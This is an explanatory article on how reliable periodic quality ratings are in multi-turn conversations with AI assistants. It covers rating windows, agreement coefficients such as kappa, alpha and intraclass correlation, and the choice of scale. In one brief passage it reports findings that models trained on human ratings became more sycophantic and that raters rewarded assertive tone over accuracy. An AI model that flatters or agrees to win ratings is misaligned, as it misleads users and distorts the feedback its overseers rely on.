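# Reliability of periodic human ratings of quality in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants

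## What is rated, by whom and how often

A periodic rating is a short judgement of quality that the user gives at intervals during a conversation with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. At each interval, called a checkpoint, a question like "How is this going?" appears, and the user picks one of a few answers before continuing the conversation. An exchange is one user message and the assistant's reply, so twelve exchanges with a checkpoint after every third yield four ratings.

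How trustworthy those four ratings are depends on choices the developer makes beforehand: who the raters are, which quality they rate, when they are asked, how many answer options they have, and how much of the conversation each rating should cover.

### Who rates, and when

A user rating comes from the person who held the conversation, and an outside rating comes from someone who only reads or hears it. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) made this distinction for telephone systems in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Their outside raters listened to recordings and tried to judge as the caller would have. Ultes and colleagues call these raters experts, though they were advanced students of computer science and engineering.

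Only users can report their own satisfaction, which varies widely from person to person. A short recommendation that pleases someone who wants a direct answer can disappoint someone who hoped for detailed steps. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a small language model could predict the scores users had given to individual replies. Without information about a user's past ratings, the model's predictions had rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.16 with the users' scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. With a summary of each user's earlier ratings, the correlation rose to 0.37. Part of that gain probably comes from knowing how generously each user scores, and a stronger model might do better. Still, the gain suggests that users' ratings depend partly on things the transcript doesn't show.

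The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), however, lists several problems with asking users for ratings. Users interpret the same question differently. In laboratory tests, they forget their assigned task and so misjudge whether it succeeded. Rating every exchange burdens them, and when rating is optional, the ratings come disproportionately from conversations that went well. Ultes and colleagues add that having callers press a button or speak a score at each exchange makes the call longer and more expensive. An outside rater can work from the recording instead, but has to guess what the caller felt.

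Raters can be asked for a score after every exchange, after every few, at random moments or only at the end. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, combined the first and last of these in one experiment. Paid raters chatted with a program for six messages a side, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting as it arrived, and scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. Raters can also score each reply after the conversation is over, when they already know how it turned out. The 115 participants whose ratings Wang and colleagues used scored 8,060 replies this way, in a questionnaire after each conversation. Most published experiments use arrangements like these. Hardly any seem to test ratings every few exchanges, so any judgment of that schedule has to rely on results from more and less frequent ratings.

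Studies also differ in which qualities they ask people to rate. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, found 21 differently named qualities, from fluency to empathy, across 20 papers on chat systems. Eleven appeared in only one paper each, and the full list could be merged into eight. The choice of quality affects how easily people can answer. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), people comparing two assistants declared a tie in 10% of verdicts on the overall winner and 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. A question as vague as "How is this going?" leaves each user to decide which qualities to consider.

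### The scale and the rating window

Raters may answer with anything from a pair of buttons to a slider. A coarse scale has few points, usually two to seven. The dialogue literature calls a rating on a short numbered scale, most often from 1 to 5, a Likert rating. Scale anchors are the labels or descriptions that define points on a scale. The questionnaire used for Wang and colleagues' data described all five points. For example, a 3 meant some inspiration but too little detail, and a 5 meant that no better reply was obvious. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) used a finer scale, recording positions on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" as numbers from 1 to 100 that were hidden from participants.

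The rating window is the stretch of conversation that an answer should cover. It may be the latest reply, everything since the last checkpoint, or the conversation so far. The question "How is this going?" doesn't specify the window, and the choice of window can change the rating.

Someone asks an assistant to help repair a budget spreadsheet, and the work takes 12 exchanges. The assistant does well in exchanges 1 to 4. At exchange 5 it breaks a formula, and the totals stay wrong until it repairs the formula at exchange 7. From there it does well to the end. The user answers bad, fine or good after exchanges 3, 6, 9 and 12, plausibly like this:

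| Checkpoint | State of the spreadsheet | If the question is about the latest reply | If it is about the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| After exchange 3 | Working | Good | Good |
| After exchange 6 | Formula still broken | Bad | Fine |
| After exchange 9 | Working since exchange 7 | Good | Fine |
| After exchange 12 | Working | Good | Good |

A user with the same opinion of the assistant can produce two different records, depending on how they read the question. If bad counts as 1, fine as 2 and good as 3, both records average 2.5, but the answers match at only two of the four checkpoints. A developer who looks only at the mean would miss this difference. Two users who agreed entirely about the assistant but read the question differently would appear to disagree. The remaining window covers everything since the last checkpoint, so the user at exchange 6 has to weigh one good exchange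 against two with a broken formula, and could justify answering either bad or fine.

The spacing of the checkpoints also affects what the ratings capture. If the assistant had repaired the formula at exchange 6, a user rating only the latest reply might have answered "good" all four times, and the ratings would not have recorded the breakage. Four such ratings cover only four of the twelve replies. Asking about the conversation so far misses less, but it makes it harder to tell when a problem occurred. The "fine" at exchange 9 reflects a mistake that the assistant made four exchanges earlier and has since fixed.

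### What the ratings are for

A developer with two candidate assistants can have people talk to each and compare the average ratings. Alternatively, in a pairwise comparison, people choose the better of two replies or conversations without scoring them. Petrova and colleagues did this with 23,404 participants and 28 models. Each participant sent every message to two unnamed assistants shown side by side, and after at least three exchanges picked a winner or declared a tie. The most important property of a method for comparing two assistants is sensitivity, meaning how readily it detects a real difference between them. A rater who scores generously does little harm as long as the same rater scores both.

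Operators of a released product use ratings for a different purpose, to monitor whether quality has changed since last week or since an update, so a "good" in March has to mean the same as it did in February. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for instance, shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic's *Data usage* page describes the answers as a satisfaction metric that cannot be used for training. Ratings within a single conversation can also warn that quality is dropping. Ultes and colleagues had in mind telephone systems that respond to such a drop by changing their behaviour during the call, which a score at the end would be too late to trigger.

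In training, developers use the ratings to change the assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a sample of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The assistant then produces many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards replies that score highly. A limited number of human judgements can therefore influence a far larger number of replies. The reward model also learns mistakes that the judges share, and training passes them on to the assistant.

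In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They started from the 68,371 slider ratings that 1,500 people gave in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants had rated up to four replies to their opening message and two replies to each later one, so the ratings showed which replies a person preferred. Training made an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, more likely to produce the preferred reply of a pair and less likely to produce the other.

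### From telephone systems to chat assistants

Much of the early work on rating conversations with machines concerned telephone services that gave out train times or bus routes. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a general way to evaluate them. Users answered a questionnaire after the call, saying how far they agreed with statements about the system, and a single answer or the mean of several gave a satisfaction score. Linear regression then showed how far that score followed from things that a record of the call could reveal. One was task success: whether caller and system had exchanged the right cities and times. The others were costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on correcting misunderstandings. The result was a formula:

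performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success corrected for chance, each cᵢ is a cost, and N converts a quantity to its distance from the average in standard deviations. The weights α and wᵢ come from the regression on users' ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, which gave a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repair utterances. Once the weights were estimated, a developer could score new calls without asking users for ratings.

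PARADISE's results were less clear-cut on real calls. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, it explained about half of the variance in satisfaction in a follow-up with 544 dialogues on three systems. Weights fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variance among experienced users of one of the systems. PARADISE could score part of a call, but only by applying weights that came from ratings of whole calls. This assumes that the same weights apply to parts of calls, which Walker and colleagues said still needed testing.

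Some studies collect a rating after every exchange. In *Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models*, Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues (2009) assumed that a user's opinion develops during the call. They had 25 participants hold scripted conversations with a telephone restaurant guide, while a hidden experimenter played its recorded prompts. After each exchange, the participants pressed a key to rate it bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. Other researchers had outside raters score recordings exchange by exchange, and called these scores Interaction Quality.

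As research turned to open-ended chat, many evaluations stopped rating the conversation as a whole. Of the 20 papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, all from 2018 or later, 16 had outside raters judge excerpts in which only the last message came from the system. Two had people rate conversations they had held themselves. Raters who see only one message from a system can hardly tell whether it contradicts itself from one reply to the next. Some recent studies follow users for much longer. For *MemUse* (2026), 40 people kept a diary with an AI companion between November 2025 and February 2026, and the researchers analysed their satisfaction with each session on a scale from 1 to 7.

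### Reliability and validity

Nine of those 40 diarists gave nearly the same score every time, and the researchers left them out of the satisfaction analysis. The nine were admirably consistent, but consistency of that kind is worthless here, because it cannot show which sessions went better. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences in what people are rating and not error:

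reliability = variance from real differences ÷ total variance

If scores across many conversations have a variance of 1.0, and 0.3 of it is error from slips, moods and different readings of the question, reliability is 0.7. The scores of a user who almost always answers 6 have very little variance to separate into real differences and error.

Validity is whether a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure, and reliable ratings can lack it. Suppose the repair at exchange 7 of the spreadsheet conversation had restored a plausible total but left out one month's rent. The user, seeing nothing wrong, answers "good" at exchanges 9 and 12, and ten outside raters who read the transcript also answer "good". The ratings all agree, but they are wrong about whether the spreadsheet is correct. They may still accurately measure how satisfied the user felt, so a rating's validity can be judged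 only once its purpose has been stated.

Evidence suggests that raters do share errors of this sort. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and others, which found that human feedback under-represented factual errors and favoured answers with an assertive tone. Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on people's ratings became wordier and more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree), and that people rewarded these traits in short-term evaluations. Recruiting more raters does not solve this problem, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between raters.

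## How agreement between raters is calculated

Measuring agreement between raters requires at least two people's ratings of the same material. A conversation with an assistant normally has one user, so agreement figures come from outside raters who read the same transcripts, or from comparing the user's ratings with an outside rater's. Asking the user to rate the transcript again a week later cannot replace a second person's ratings. Tinsley and Weiss (1975) rejected that method in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* because three raters who disagreed completely could still each repeat their own earlier scores.

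### One hundred checkpoints

Suppose two outside raters read 25 conversations with four checkpoints in each, and call every checkpoint good, fine or bad. Their answers might fall like this:

| | Second rater: good | Second rater: fine | Second rater: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: good | 70 | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| First rater: fine | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| First rater: bad | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
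| Total | 80 | 14 | 6 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of checkpoints at which both raters gave the same answer, here (70 + 4 + 2) / 100 = 76%. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. Each rater says "good" 80% of the time. If both answered at random in their usual proportions, they would both say "good" at 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of checkpoints, both "fine" at about 2% and both "bad" at 0.4%. They would therefore agree at 66.3% of checkpoints. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that people choosing evenly at random agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three, so raw agreement makes a scale with fewer categories look more reliable.

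Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the two raters, κ = (0.76 − 0.6632) / (1 − 0.6632) ≈ 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

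Plain kappa ignores the order of the answers, so a good/bad split counts no more heavily than a good/fine split. It suits unordered categories, such as types of complaint, better than a rating scale. In *Weighted kappa* (1968), Cohen gave each kind of disagreement its own weight. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between two answers divided by the longest distance on the scale, which is how Ultes and colleagues weighted ratings of telephone calls. Good/fine and fine/bad splits then cost 0.5 each, and good/bad splits cost 1. Weighted kappa compares the average penalty observed, Dₒ, with the average penalty expected by chance, Dₑ:

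κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The 16 good/fine splits, 4 fine/bad splits and 4 good/bad splits give Dₒ = (8 + 2 + 4) / 100 = 0.14. By chance, the raters would split good/fine at 22.4% of checkpoints, fine/bad at 1.7% and good/bad at 9.6%. Applying the same weights gives Dₑ ≈ 0.216, so weighted kappa is about 0.35. This is higher than plain kappa because most disagreements are between neighbouring answers.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, but estimates chance from all raters' answers pooled together. It can be calculated for any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it can be used when raters skip checkpoints. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1. For an interval scale, whose steps are equal, the distance is the squared difference between the scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing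 Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculated alpha three ways from the same ratings of 12 items by four observers, with some ratings missing, and obtained 0.74 with unordered categories, 0.82 with ordered ones and 0.85 with an interval scale.

The ordinal version needs some care on a scale like this one. It defines the distance between two answers as the number of ratings that fall between them, plus half the ratings given to each of those answers. The two raters together said "bad" 12 times, "fine" 28 times and "good" 160 times. The squared distance is 20² = 400 between bad and fine, and 94² = 8,836 between fine and good. Because "good" is so common, a good/fine split counts about 22 times as much as a fine/bad split, which may not suit a developer who mainly wants to catch bad stretches of conversation.

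Kappa and alpha also differ in how they treat a generous rater paired with a harsh one. Kappa uses each rater's own proportions to estimate chance agreement, so for a given raw agreement it is higher when those proportions differ. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled estimate, such as alpha's, when the aim is to learn how well a rating procedure would work when other people use it. They add that the two usually differ little in practice.

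### Same order, different scores

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two raters agree on the order of checkpoints. Each rater's scores are converted to ranks, with tied scores sharing their average rank, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. The calculation still works on a three-point scale, where nearly all scores are tied.

Two raters' scores can be highly correlated even if the raters never agree. For example, if one rater scores four checkpoints bad, bad, fine, fine, and a more generous rater scores them fine, fine, good, good, then ρ is 1 because both put the checkpoints in the same order. But raw agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.33, because they never give the same checkpoint the same rating. Ultes and colleagues make the same point about any two sets of ratings that differ by a constant.

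The intraclass correlation can count such a shift as error or ignore it. It is a version of the reliability ratio, the variance from real differences divided by total variance. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, start from a model of a single rating:

xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + (ab)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Applied to checkpoints, μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how generous rater i is, and bⱼ is how good checkpoint j is. The term (ab)ᵢⱼ is the rater's departure from their usual tendencies at that particular checkpoint, and eᵢⱼ is random error. An analysis of variance then yields three quantities: BMS, the variation between checkpoints; JMS, the variation between raters' averages; and EMS, what remains. With n checkpoints and k raters, Shrout and Fleiss estimate the reliability of a single rating in two ways:

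agreement = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)·EMS + k·(JMS − EMS)/n)

consistency = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)·EMS)

In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges rate six targets. Consistency is 0.71 but agreement is only 0.29, because some judges score much higher than others. A third formula, for studies in which different judges rate each target, gives 0.17. Shrout and Fleiss complain that researchers often don't report which formula they used, even though the results can differ this much.

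Tinsley and Weiss give an even starker example, in which three raters score ten counsellors and the scores differ by exactly two points from one rater to the next. The intraclass correlation is 1.00 if the difference in level is ignored and 0.18 if it counts as error. The 0.18 comes from a formula that assumes different judges rated each counsellor. Since the same three people rated everyone, Shrout and Fleiss's agreement formula fits better, and it gives 0.36.

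Consistency is usually enough for comparing two assistants if the same raters score both. Monitoring requires agreement, because most of this week's raters are different from last week's, and a more generous group could make the assistant seem to have improved.

Applied to the 100 checkpoints, the coefficients come out as follows, with bad, fine and good scored 1, 2 and 3 where a method needs numbers:

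| Coefficient | How it treats the scale | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Ignores order | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | Ignores order | 0.29 |
| Kappa with linear weights | Equal steps | 0.35 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | Ignores order | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Uses ranks | 0.40 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | Equal steps, squared differences | 0.43 |
| Intraclass correlation, agreement | Equal steps, squared differences | 0.43 |
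| Spearman's ρ | Uses ranks | 0.40 |

Ordinal alpha and Spearman's ρ use only the order of the answers. Linearly weighted kappa, interval alpha and the intraclass correlation also assume that the step from bad to fine is as large as the step from fine to good. Tinsley and Weiss accept that assumption for most rating scales but warn that it distorts the result when the steps are grossly unequal.

The best-known labels for these values come from Landis and Koch in 1977, who divided the range from 0 to 1 into five bands, each 0.20 wide, and called them, from lowest to highest, slight, fair, moderate, substantial and almost perfect. They acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Krippendorff has been stricter. Artstein and Poesio trace a widely used rule to his 1980 book, in which values above 0.8 are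 good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. By 2004 he was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The two raters' agreement is therefore fair on plain kappa and moderate on the intraclass correlation, and it does not meet Krippendorff's standard on any chance-corrected coefficient in the table.

The kappa values are also less precise than two decimals suggest. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) corrected earlier formulas that tended to overstate the uncertainty of kappa. Even with the correction, the 95% interval around 0.29 runs from about 0.09 to 0.48, which covers three of Landis and Koch's labels.

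### When most answers are "good"

Many researchers have objected that kappa can be unfairly low for two raters who give the same answer three times out of four. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the problem in 1990. When one answer dominates, expected agreement is high, and correcting for it can turn a high raw agreement into a low kappa. If the 76 agreements in the table had been 26 good, 25 fine and 25 bad, with the same 24 disagreements, kappa would have been about 0.64.

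*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows that kappa can change even when the percentage of agreement stays the same. In its example, two examiners rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53, or 88%. With 52 of those agreements on "yes" and one on "no", kappa was 0.18. Redistributing the 53 agreements into 27 and 26 raised kappa to 0.77.

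Artstein and Poesio accept the arithmetic but defend the low value. They argue that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and that when one category is very common, raters can agree often without doing so. The test is whether they agree on the rare category. In the 100-checkpoint table, the raters agree 92% of the time on whether a checkpoint is bad. But of the six checkpoints the first rater called bad, the second called two bad, two fine and two good. That should worry anyone hoping to use these ratings to find failing conversations. The disagreement is reflected in the kappa for bad against not bad, which is 0.29, but not in the 92%.

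This seems to me the better argument for most uses of periodic ratings, where the rare bad answers carry much of the information.

A low kappa can still be misleading, because the cause may be careless raters or a sample with too few bad checkpoints to test them. Tinsley and Weiss show the same problem with another set of invented scores, in which three raters gave ten counsellors only 3s, 4s and 5s on a nine-point scale. An index based on the assumption that random raters would use all nine points equally gives a reliability of 0.93. The intraclass correlation, which depends on how much the counsellors differ from one another, is slightly below zero. They suggested having the same raters judge people known to differ widely. For an assistant, that would mean adding conversations known to have gone wrong.

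Other researchers change the correction for chance. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is small when one answer dominates. With q possible answers used in proportions πₖ, the estimate is Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1). For the two raters that is 0.17, where kappa's estimate was 0.66, and AC1 comes to 0.71. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC1 as less sensitive to skewed data, but warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to it. Vach and Gerke's *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* argues that the two coefficients compare raw agreement with conceptually different things. An AC1 of 0.71 would be a poor guide to how well these raters recognise a bad checkpoint. Publishing the full table of counts lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they need.

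### More raters, more checkpoints

Averaging several people's ratings of the same checkpoint makes the result more reliable, as long as their errors are independent. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of m raters from the reliability of one, r:

r_m = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.30, three raters together have a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 ≈ 0.56, and ten have 3.0 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81. The first few raters help most, since the second and third add 0.26 and the next seven add only 0.25.

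The higher reliability figure applies only to the average of the raters' scores. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study by Bayes in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The mean ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but a single observer's ratings had a reliability below 0.30, and Bayes still drew conclusions about single observers. A developer could make the same mistake by having ten outside raters score some transcripts, finding that their average score has a reliability of 0.81, and then relying on one user's tap on "bad" to change what the assistant does next.

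Adding checkpoints to the same conversation helps less than adding raters or conversations. A user who is pleased after exchange 3 will probably still be pleased after exchange 6, because the task, the assistant and the user's leniency are the same. If the question covers the conversation so far, both answers also partly describe the same exchanges. Ultes and colleagues criticised earlier models of call quality for treating the exchanges in a call as statistically independent, and built a model in which each estimate depended on the previous one.

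The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate when every pair of ratings in a conversation has the same correlation, r. With N ratings in total and m per conversation, the effective number of independent ratings is:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

If 100 conversations each receive four ratings, and ratings of the same conversation have a correlation of 0.6, the 400 ratings provide about as much information as 400 / 2.8 ≈ 143 independent ratings. If 80% of them are "good", the margin of error is nearly 7 percentage points, but treating all 400 as independent gives about 4. An apparent fall from 80% to 75% after an update could then be mistaken for a real one.

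Asking for ratings more often adds little information. Twelve ratings from each of the 100 conversations would provide about as much information as 158 independent ratings, and no number of ratings per conversation could raise that figure above 167. One rating from each of 400 unrelated conversations would provide far more. These figures are approximate because neighbouring ratings in real conversations are probably more alike than distant ones. They also apply only to estimates of average quality. The correlation between ratings helps when measuring whether quality falls between the start and end of a conversation, because each user serves as their own point of comparison.

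The same dependence affects the agreement coefficients. The 100 checkpoints in the table came from 25 conversations, so the already wide interval around kappa (0.09 to 0.48) is probably too narrow.

### Error or taste

All of these calculations treat disagreement as a flaw in the ratings. That is reasonable if there is a right answer that raters sometimes miss. Artstein and Poesio take this view of the annotation work they survey, where inconsistency means that either some annotators are wrong or the scheme doesn't suit the material. On this view, the remedy is clearer instructions or better raters, and averaging the ratings brings the result closer to the right answer.

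Others think much of the disagreement is real, and that two users can rate the same reply differently without either being mistaken. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) warn that forcing raters to agree can make annotations less valid, a concern they tested with separate groups of researchers. They cite Basile and others (2021), who argued that insisting on a single correct label hides how complex and subjective people's judgements are.

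How a developer should use an average depends on whether raters disagree because of error or taste. Suppose ten people rate two assistants. The first gets five "good" and five "bad", and the second gets ten "fine". On a scale of 1 to 3, both average 2. If the split is error, the assistants may well be equally good, and the developer should collect more ratings. If it is taste, the first assistant suits half the people well and fails the other half, so the average doesn't describe anyone's experience. The developer would do better to look at the spread of answers or find out what separates the two groups.

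Taste also limits how much outside ratings can reveal about a particular user's opinion. Assume the earlier single-rater reliability of 0.30 and equally generous raters. If the other 70% of the variance is random error, the average of ten outside ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with the user's real opinion, compared with 0.55 for the user's own rating. If the 70% is taste, the user's own rating matches their opinion exactly, and the outside average has a correlation of 0.49 with it. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the ten-rater average a reliability of 0.81 in both cases, because it measures how well the average reflects what people in general think.

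Ratings collected once cannot show whether raters disagree because of taste or because of slips. In Shrout and Fleiss's model, taste belongs in (ab)ᵢⱼ, a rater's particular reaction to a particular checkpoint, and slips belong in eᵢⱼ. Shrout and Fleiss note that the two cannot be estimated separately unless each judge rates each target more than once. Separating them therefore requires repeat ratings, which Tinsley and Weiss rejected as a measure of agreement. Tinsley and Weiss also note that people who rate the same recording again after a short interval tend to remember their first answer, which would make slips look like settled taste.

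## What a scale of few points can record

Even a rater who has consistent preferences and makes no mistakes must reduce an impression of the conversation to one of a few answers. Two users who both answer "good" may have had quite different impressions, and no agreement coefficient can recover that difference because the ratings are identical.

### From an impression to an answer

A common model treats felt quality as a continuous quantity and the points of the scale as bands of it. Below a lower threshold the user answers "bad", above an upper one "good", and in between "fine". Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, work with a version known as the graded response model. Applied to checkpoints, it has two steps:

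γ = θ + e

answer k, if βₖ₋₁ < γ < βₖ

Here θ is the real quality of a checkpoint, in standard deviations from the average, and e is random error with standard deviation σ. Their sum, γ, is the quality the rater perceives at that moment, and the βs are the thresholds. A rater answers "good" with probability Φ((θ − β) / σ), where β is the upper threshold and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value.

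Rounding γ to a few answers costs something even if σ is zero. One measure of the cost is information, counted in bits. The answer to a yes/no question conveys one bit when yes and no are equally likely. The most that a rating can convey depends on pₖ, the share of ratings that fall on each answer:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A rating on a three-point scale carries at most 1.58 bits, which happens when raters choose all three answers equally often. In the 100-checkpoint table, each rater said "good" 80 times, "fine" 14 times and "bad" 6 times, which gives an average of 0.26 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.90 bits per rating. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings split evenly across the checkpoints would carry more, at 1 bit each.

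The other measure is the correlation between the rating and the felt quality. If felt quality is normally distributed and the answers score 1, 2 and 3, then:

correlation = Σ φ(zₖ) / s

where φ(zₖ) is the height of the normal curve at each threshold and s is the standard deviation of the scores. For three equally common answers this gives (0.364 + 0.364) / 0.816 = 0.89. For the 80/14/6 split it gives (0.119 + 0.280) / 0.559 = 0.71.

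The number of ratings a developer needs to detect a small difference in average quality between two assistants is proportional to 1 / correlation². If the three answers are equally common, the developer needs about 26% more ratings than on a scale with unlimited points. With the 80/14/6 split, the developer needs nearly twice as many as on the unlimited scale.

### Ceilings and thresholds

Most of the loss in the skewed ratings comes from the top answer. Every checkpoint outside the worst fifth gets "good", so the ratings hardly change if an assistant's typical replies improve from decent to excellent. This is a ceiling effect, and an extra point helps only if it splits the top answer. Dividing the "good" answers evenly between "good" and "excellent" would raise the correlation from 0.71 to 0.90, while dividing the six "bad" answers between "bad" and "terrible" would leave it at about 0.70.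 A developer who mainly wants to catch failing conversations may not mind the ceiling, since both thresholds are already at the low end, where they are needed for that purpose.

Raters also place their thresholds differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' mean scores on a 1–5 scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another did so in 81%. A rater who sets every threshold half a standard deviation higher gives the same ratings as one who finds every conversation half a standard deviation worse, so when each conversation has a single rater, nobody can tell which kind of rater gave the ratings.

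Averaging several ratings of the same checkpoint can make these differences useful. Suppose three raters perceive the same quality at every checkpoint and make no mistakes. If they all answer "good" for the best 80% of checkpoints, three ratings provide no more information than one. But if one answers "good" for the best 80%, another for the best half and the third for the best fifth, the number of "good" answers sorts the checkpoints into four bands of quality.

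Random error can help in a similar way, because it makes the share of raters who answer "good" rise gradually with quality, but it helps little far above the threshold. With σ at 0.5 and a shared threshold that produces 80% "good" overall, a checkpoint one standard deviation below average gets "good" from 45% of raters, an average one from 97% and one a standard deviation above average from practically everyone. Fewer than ten raters per checkpoint would usually be enough to tell the first from the second, but telling the second from the third would take hundreds. Adding raters therefore recovers some of the detail lost to rounding, but very little of the detail lost far above a shared threshold.

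### How many points people can use

Under the model, adding points never makes a scale worse, provided that people can use them. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) tested this on 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester. Each person rated five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as promptness and cleanliness, once on each scale from 2 to 11 points and once on a 101-point scale. The scales came in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the whole questionnaire. They also gave the shop or restaurant an overall score from 0 to 100, and rated each scale for speed and for how well it let them express their feelings.

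| Points on the scale | Correlation with own ratings weeks later | Correlation with overall score | "Quick to use" (0–100) | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Scales with two to four points did worst on nearly every measure, and Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten. The differences are modest, though. Those in the third column were not statistically significant, while in the second column the three-point scale was significantly worse than every scale with six to eleven points. The high correlations also make all the scales look more reliable than they are. Each person rated only one business, so someone who habitually scores generously would look reliable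 here without telling good service from bad. People also answered the same five questions eleven times in a row, so they could have remembered their earlier answers.

Preston and Colman cite earlier studies that disagreed. In a 1971 experiment by Matell and Jacoby, reliability and validity did not depend on the number of points, from 2 to 19. In a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti and others, agreement between raters rose as the scale grew to seven points and then hardly changed, even at 100.

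Sun and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the conflict. They simulated ratings with the threshold model on scales of 2 to 100 points. When σ stayed the same regardless of the number of points, the ratings tracked true quality better as points were added, with most of the gain in the first four to six and little after ten. They then let σ grow with the number of points, on the theory that people struggle to tell neighbouring answers apart on a long scale. The ratings then tracked quality best with seven points if error grew slowly, five if it grew at a medium rate and four if it grew fast. These rates are assumptions, so the simulation cannot show which number suits real users. They also spaced the thresholds evenly across the range of quality, which leaves out the ceiling that makes extra points most useful.

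The fall from 0.94 on Preston and Colman's eight- and nine-point scales to 0.90 on the 101-point scale suggests that error does grow somewhat on finer scales. But a finer scale did better in an experiment closer to periodic ratings, a 2024 study by Haslbeck and others that Sun and colleagues describe. Participants reported their mood six times a day for 14 days, using either a seven-point scale or a slider, and the slider ratings were generally more strongly correlated with separate measures of mental health problems. A coarse scale may round away small changes from one moment to the next.

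Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items, including answers to open-ended questions, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students could use fractions on all three scales, so only the range of numbers differed. The reliability of their average score barely changed, at 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. Agreement between that average and the average of six language models varied a little more, from 0.805 on the 0–10 scale to 0.853 on the 0–5 scale. On the open-ended questions the order reversed and agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, though with only 25 items this may be chance.

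Language models used as raters are also sensitive to the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 versions of a scale. Changing only the number of points shifted a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved 18% of texts into a different third of the scale. The shifts were nearly twice as large when the models had to answer in whole numbers as when they could use fractions. A developer who has a model rate conversations and switches from a three-point scale to a five-point one could mistake the effect of the new scale for a change in the assistant.

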